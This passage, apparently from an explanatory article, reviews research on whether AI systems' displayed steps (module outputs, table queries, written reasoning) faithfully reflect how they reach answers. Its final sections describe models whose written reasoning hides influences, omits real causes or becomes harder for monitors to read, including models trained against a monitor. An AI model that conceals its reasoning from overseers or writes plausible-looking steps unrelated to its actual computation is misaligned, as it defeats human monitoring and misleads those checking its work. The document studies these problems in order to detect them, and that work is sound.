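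To score the modules, experts drew the boxes each module should select in 536 examples from NLVR2, a set of true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs. A selected box counted as correct if the module gave it a probability above 0.5 and it sufficiently overlapped an expert's box. The faithfulness score (F1) combines the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of the experts' boxes the module found. The best possible score was 0.89, because the software that proposed the boxes missed some objects.

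The step labels came from a different dataset, which the researchers used to pre-train the modules for finding and filtering objects. They also tried different counting modules. In some versions, they gave each module only its own part of the sentence, so that the module for "dogs" could not also use the word "black".

| Network | Answer accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
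| Restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter, step labels | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, rest of sentence hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, rest of sentence hidden, step labels | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Step labels improved faithfulness without lowering accuracy, but changing the counting module improved faithfulness more. The flexible counting module receives image features as well as the boxes that earlier modules selected, so it can find the objects itself. In one case it correctly counted three objects although the finding module's output was meaningless. The restricted counting module uses only the boxes and their probabilities, so it depends on the earlier modules to find the right objects.

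For questions about text, Subramanian and colleagues used DROP and measured how much probability each module gave to the passages that people had marked:

I = −Σ ln(probability on marked passage i)

Labels for the modules that find numbers and dates reduced the average from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The modules for finding and filtering text also improved, although they had no labels of their own.

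More faithful modules sometimes generalised better to new kinds of question. In one test, the network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then answered questions about minimums and "less than". Module labels raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. On the picture task, however, the least faithful network tended to generalise best.

#### Testing the steps by changing them

Subramanian and colleagues measured whether the modules' outputs matched human labels. A more direct test of faithfulness is to change something and see whether the answer changes as the displayed steps imply. Suppose a system marks Ana's and Ben's goals and answers 7. The table below shows how three changes to the data would reveal what it computed.

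| Change to the table | Answer if it added goals | If it added assists | If it copied Cleo's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ana's goals: 3 to 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben's assists: 2 to 6 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Cleo's goals: 7 to 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

A thorough test changes the cells that the system marked, which should change the answer in the predicted way, and separately changes the other cells, which should not change the answer. If the test changed only the marked cells, a system that added up every number in the table could pass, because its answer would change too. Cho and colleagues ran part of this test when they changed values in the baseball tables that were irrelevant to the answers.

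A system that passes may still not have used the cells it marked. If one output layer marks 3 and 4 while another separately adds them, both will respond correctly to new data. To test whether the answer depends on the marks, a researcher has to change the marks and leave the table unchanged. If only Ana's 3 remains marked, the answer will become 3 if it depends on the marks, or stay at 7 if it was computed separately. A cell selector that computes its answer from the marked cells passes this second test by design.

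For written reasoning, the equivalent is to replace "3 + 4" with "3 + 5" and let the model continue. An answer of 8 shows that the model used the altered step, but an answer of 7 could mean either that it ignored the step or that it reread the table and corrected the mistake. In the small arithmetic transformers described earlier, such changes had almost no effect once the training steps contained too many errors.

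Researchers can also add an influence to the question and check whether the reasoning reveals it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tests 12 language models this way. Some questions contain a hint at the answer, and others come with instructions that reward deliberate mistakes. A second model reads the reasoning, without the final answer, and tries to detect the influence. A version for tables might add "I think it's 7" to the question about Ana and Ben. If the model then answers 7 more often but writes only about adding goals, its steps leave out part of what caused the answer.

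Answer quality is a poor guide to faithfulness. In RSAT, the system that cites cells for each step, removing the reward for faithful citations slightly improved the answers but made the citations far less faithful.

### What readers can catch

To test whether people can use a system's steps, Berant and colleagues asked 35 crowd workers to judge queries generated by a parser for WikiTableQuestions. Each worker saw 20 questions, each with seven candidate queries in random order, and had to pick a correct query or say there was none. As in the earlier labelling task, each query came with a plain-English description and highlighted cells.

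One question was how many more ships sank in Lake Huron than in Lake Erie. A correct query highlighted the rows for those two lakes, while a wrong one highlighted the rows for Huron and Superior. Workers could see the difference without understanding the parser's formal language. People shown only the formal queries could not identify the correct ones.

With the explanations, the workers made the right choice in 78.4% of cases. That figure combines two different tasks, which the study's other results make it possible to separate:

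| Candidates | Cases | Right choices | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct query | 392 | 312 | 80% |
| No correct query | 308 | About 237 | About 77% |

The second row is the closest the study comes to a detection rate. When every query was wrong, workers rejected them all about 77% of the time and accepted a wrong one about 23%. A worker who always replied "none" would have been right in 44% of all cases, so the explanations were useful.

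The workers also rejected some good queries. Their choices were correct for 44.6% of questions, compared with 37.1% for the parser's first choice. Using the parser's first choice whenever a worker rejected every candidate raised the figure to 48.7%. The highest possible score was 56%, because the other 44% of questions had no correct candidate.

Highlighting mainly saved time. In a separate comparison of two groups of ten workers, those who saw highlighted cells took an average of 16.2 minutes for 20 questions, while those who had only the descriptions took 24.7 minutes. Both groups were equally accurate.

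The workers judged queries from a parser that had learned from answers alone. Readers could check its work because software could translate its queries into English, which did not depend on step labels. Labels can still make more of the queries correct, as they did when Berant and colleagues retrained the parser on queries that workers had marked as correct. But the remaining mistakes could be harder to spot, and the researchers did not test whether readers could catch the retrained parser's mistakes.

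The user study also covered only single tables from Wikipedia, where a reader can often see all the relevant cells at once. A wrong filter in a query that joins several large tables would probably be harder to notice. Jian and colleagues found that such logic errors caused two thirds of their model's failures. Other evidence on readability comes from language models instead of people; for example, GPT-5 gave higher ratings to the reasoning of *V-tableR1*.

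### Reasoning that only looks right

Training directly on visible reasoning could make it less useful for checking a model. If a judge rewards steps that look sound, the model may learn to write such steps regardless of how it reached its answer. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways written reasoning can become less informative, including training against a monitor that reads it and accidentally letting the reasoning influence the grade. Rewarding only the final output may also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

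The concern grows as models have less need to write out their steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Adding 3 and 4 from a small table is far easier, so a current model's written steps for such a question may have little to do with how it found the answer.

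Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pre-training improves models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. They call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder.

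One possible remedy is to reward reasoning for being informative instead of for looking right. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The reward needs no labels or monitor, so the model is not trained to satisfy a judge. This training made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one trained against a monitor. With such a reward, a model that adds up assists should say so, which would let a reader catch the mistake. But reasoning that merely repeats the answer also reveals the output, so this reward alone does not guarantee useful steps.

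Queries and cell references have an advantage over written reasoning because a computer can check them. If a system runs the query it displays and returns the result unchanged, that query produced the answer, regardless of how the model came up with it. A reader can run the query again to confirm this. Software can also check that a cited cell exists, that it contains the quoted value, and that the cited values add up to the stated total.

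*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar distinction for training. It uses automatic checks instead of a learned judge, comparing each operation with a declaration of the input and output types it allows. These checks need no step labels and give a model much less to exploit than a learned judge does.

However, these checks miss some errors. A type check would reject a sum of player names but accept a sum of assists, since assists are numbers too. On the Ana and Ben question, the sum of assists also passes every other automatic check described here, because the cells exist, they contain 5 and 2, and the total is 7. But the question was about goals. A reader can catch this mistake by looking at the column header, provided that the system shows which column it used.
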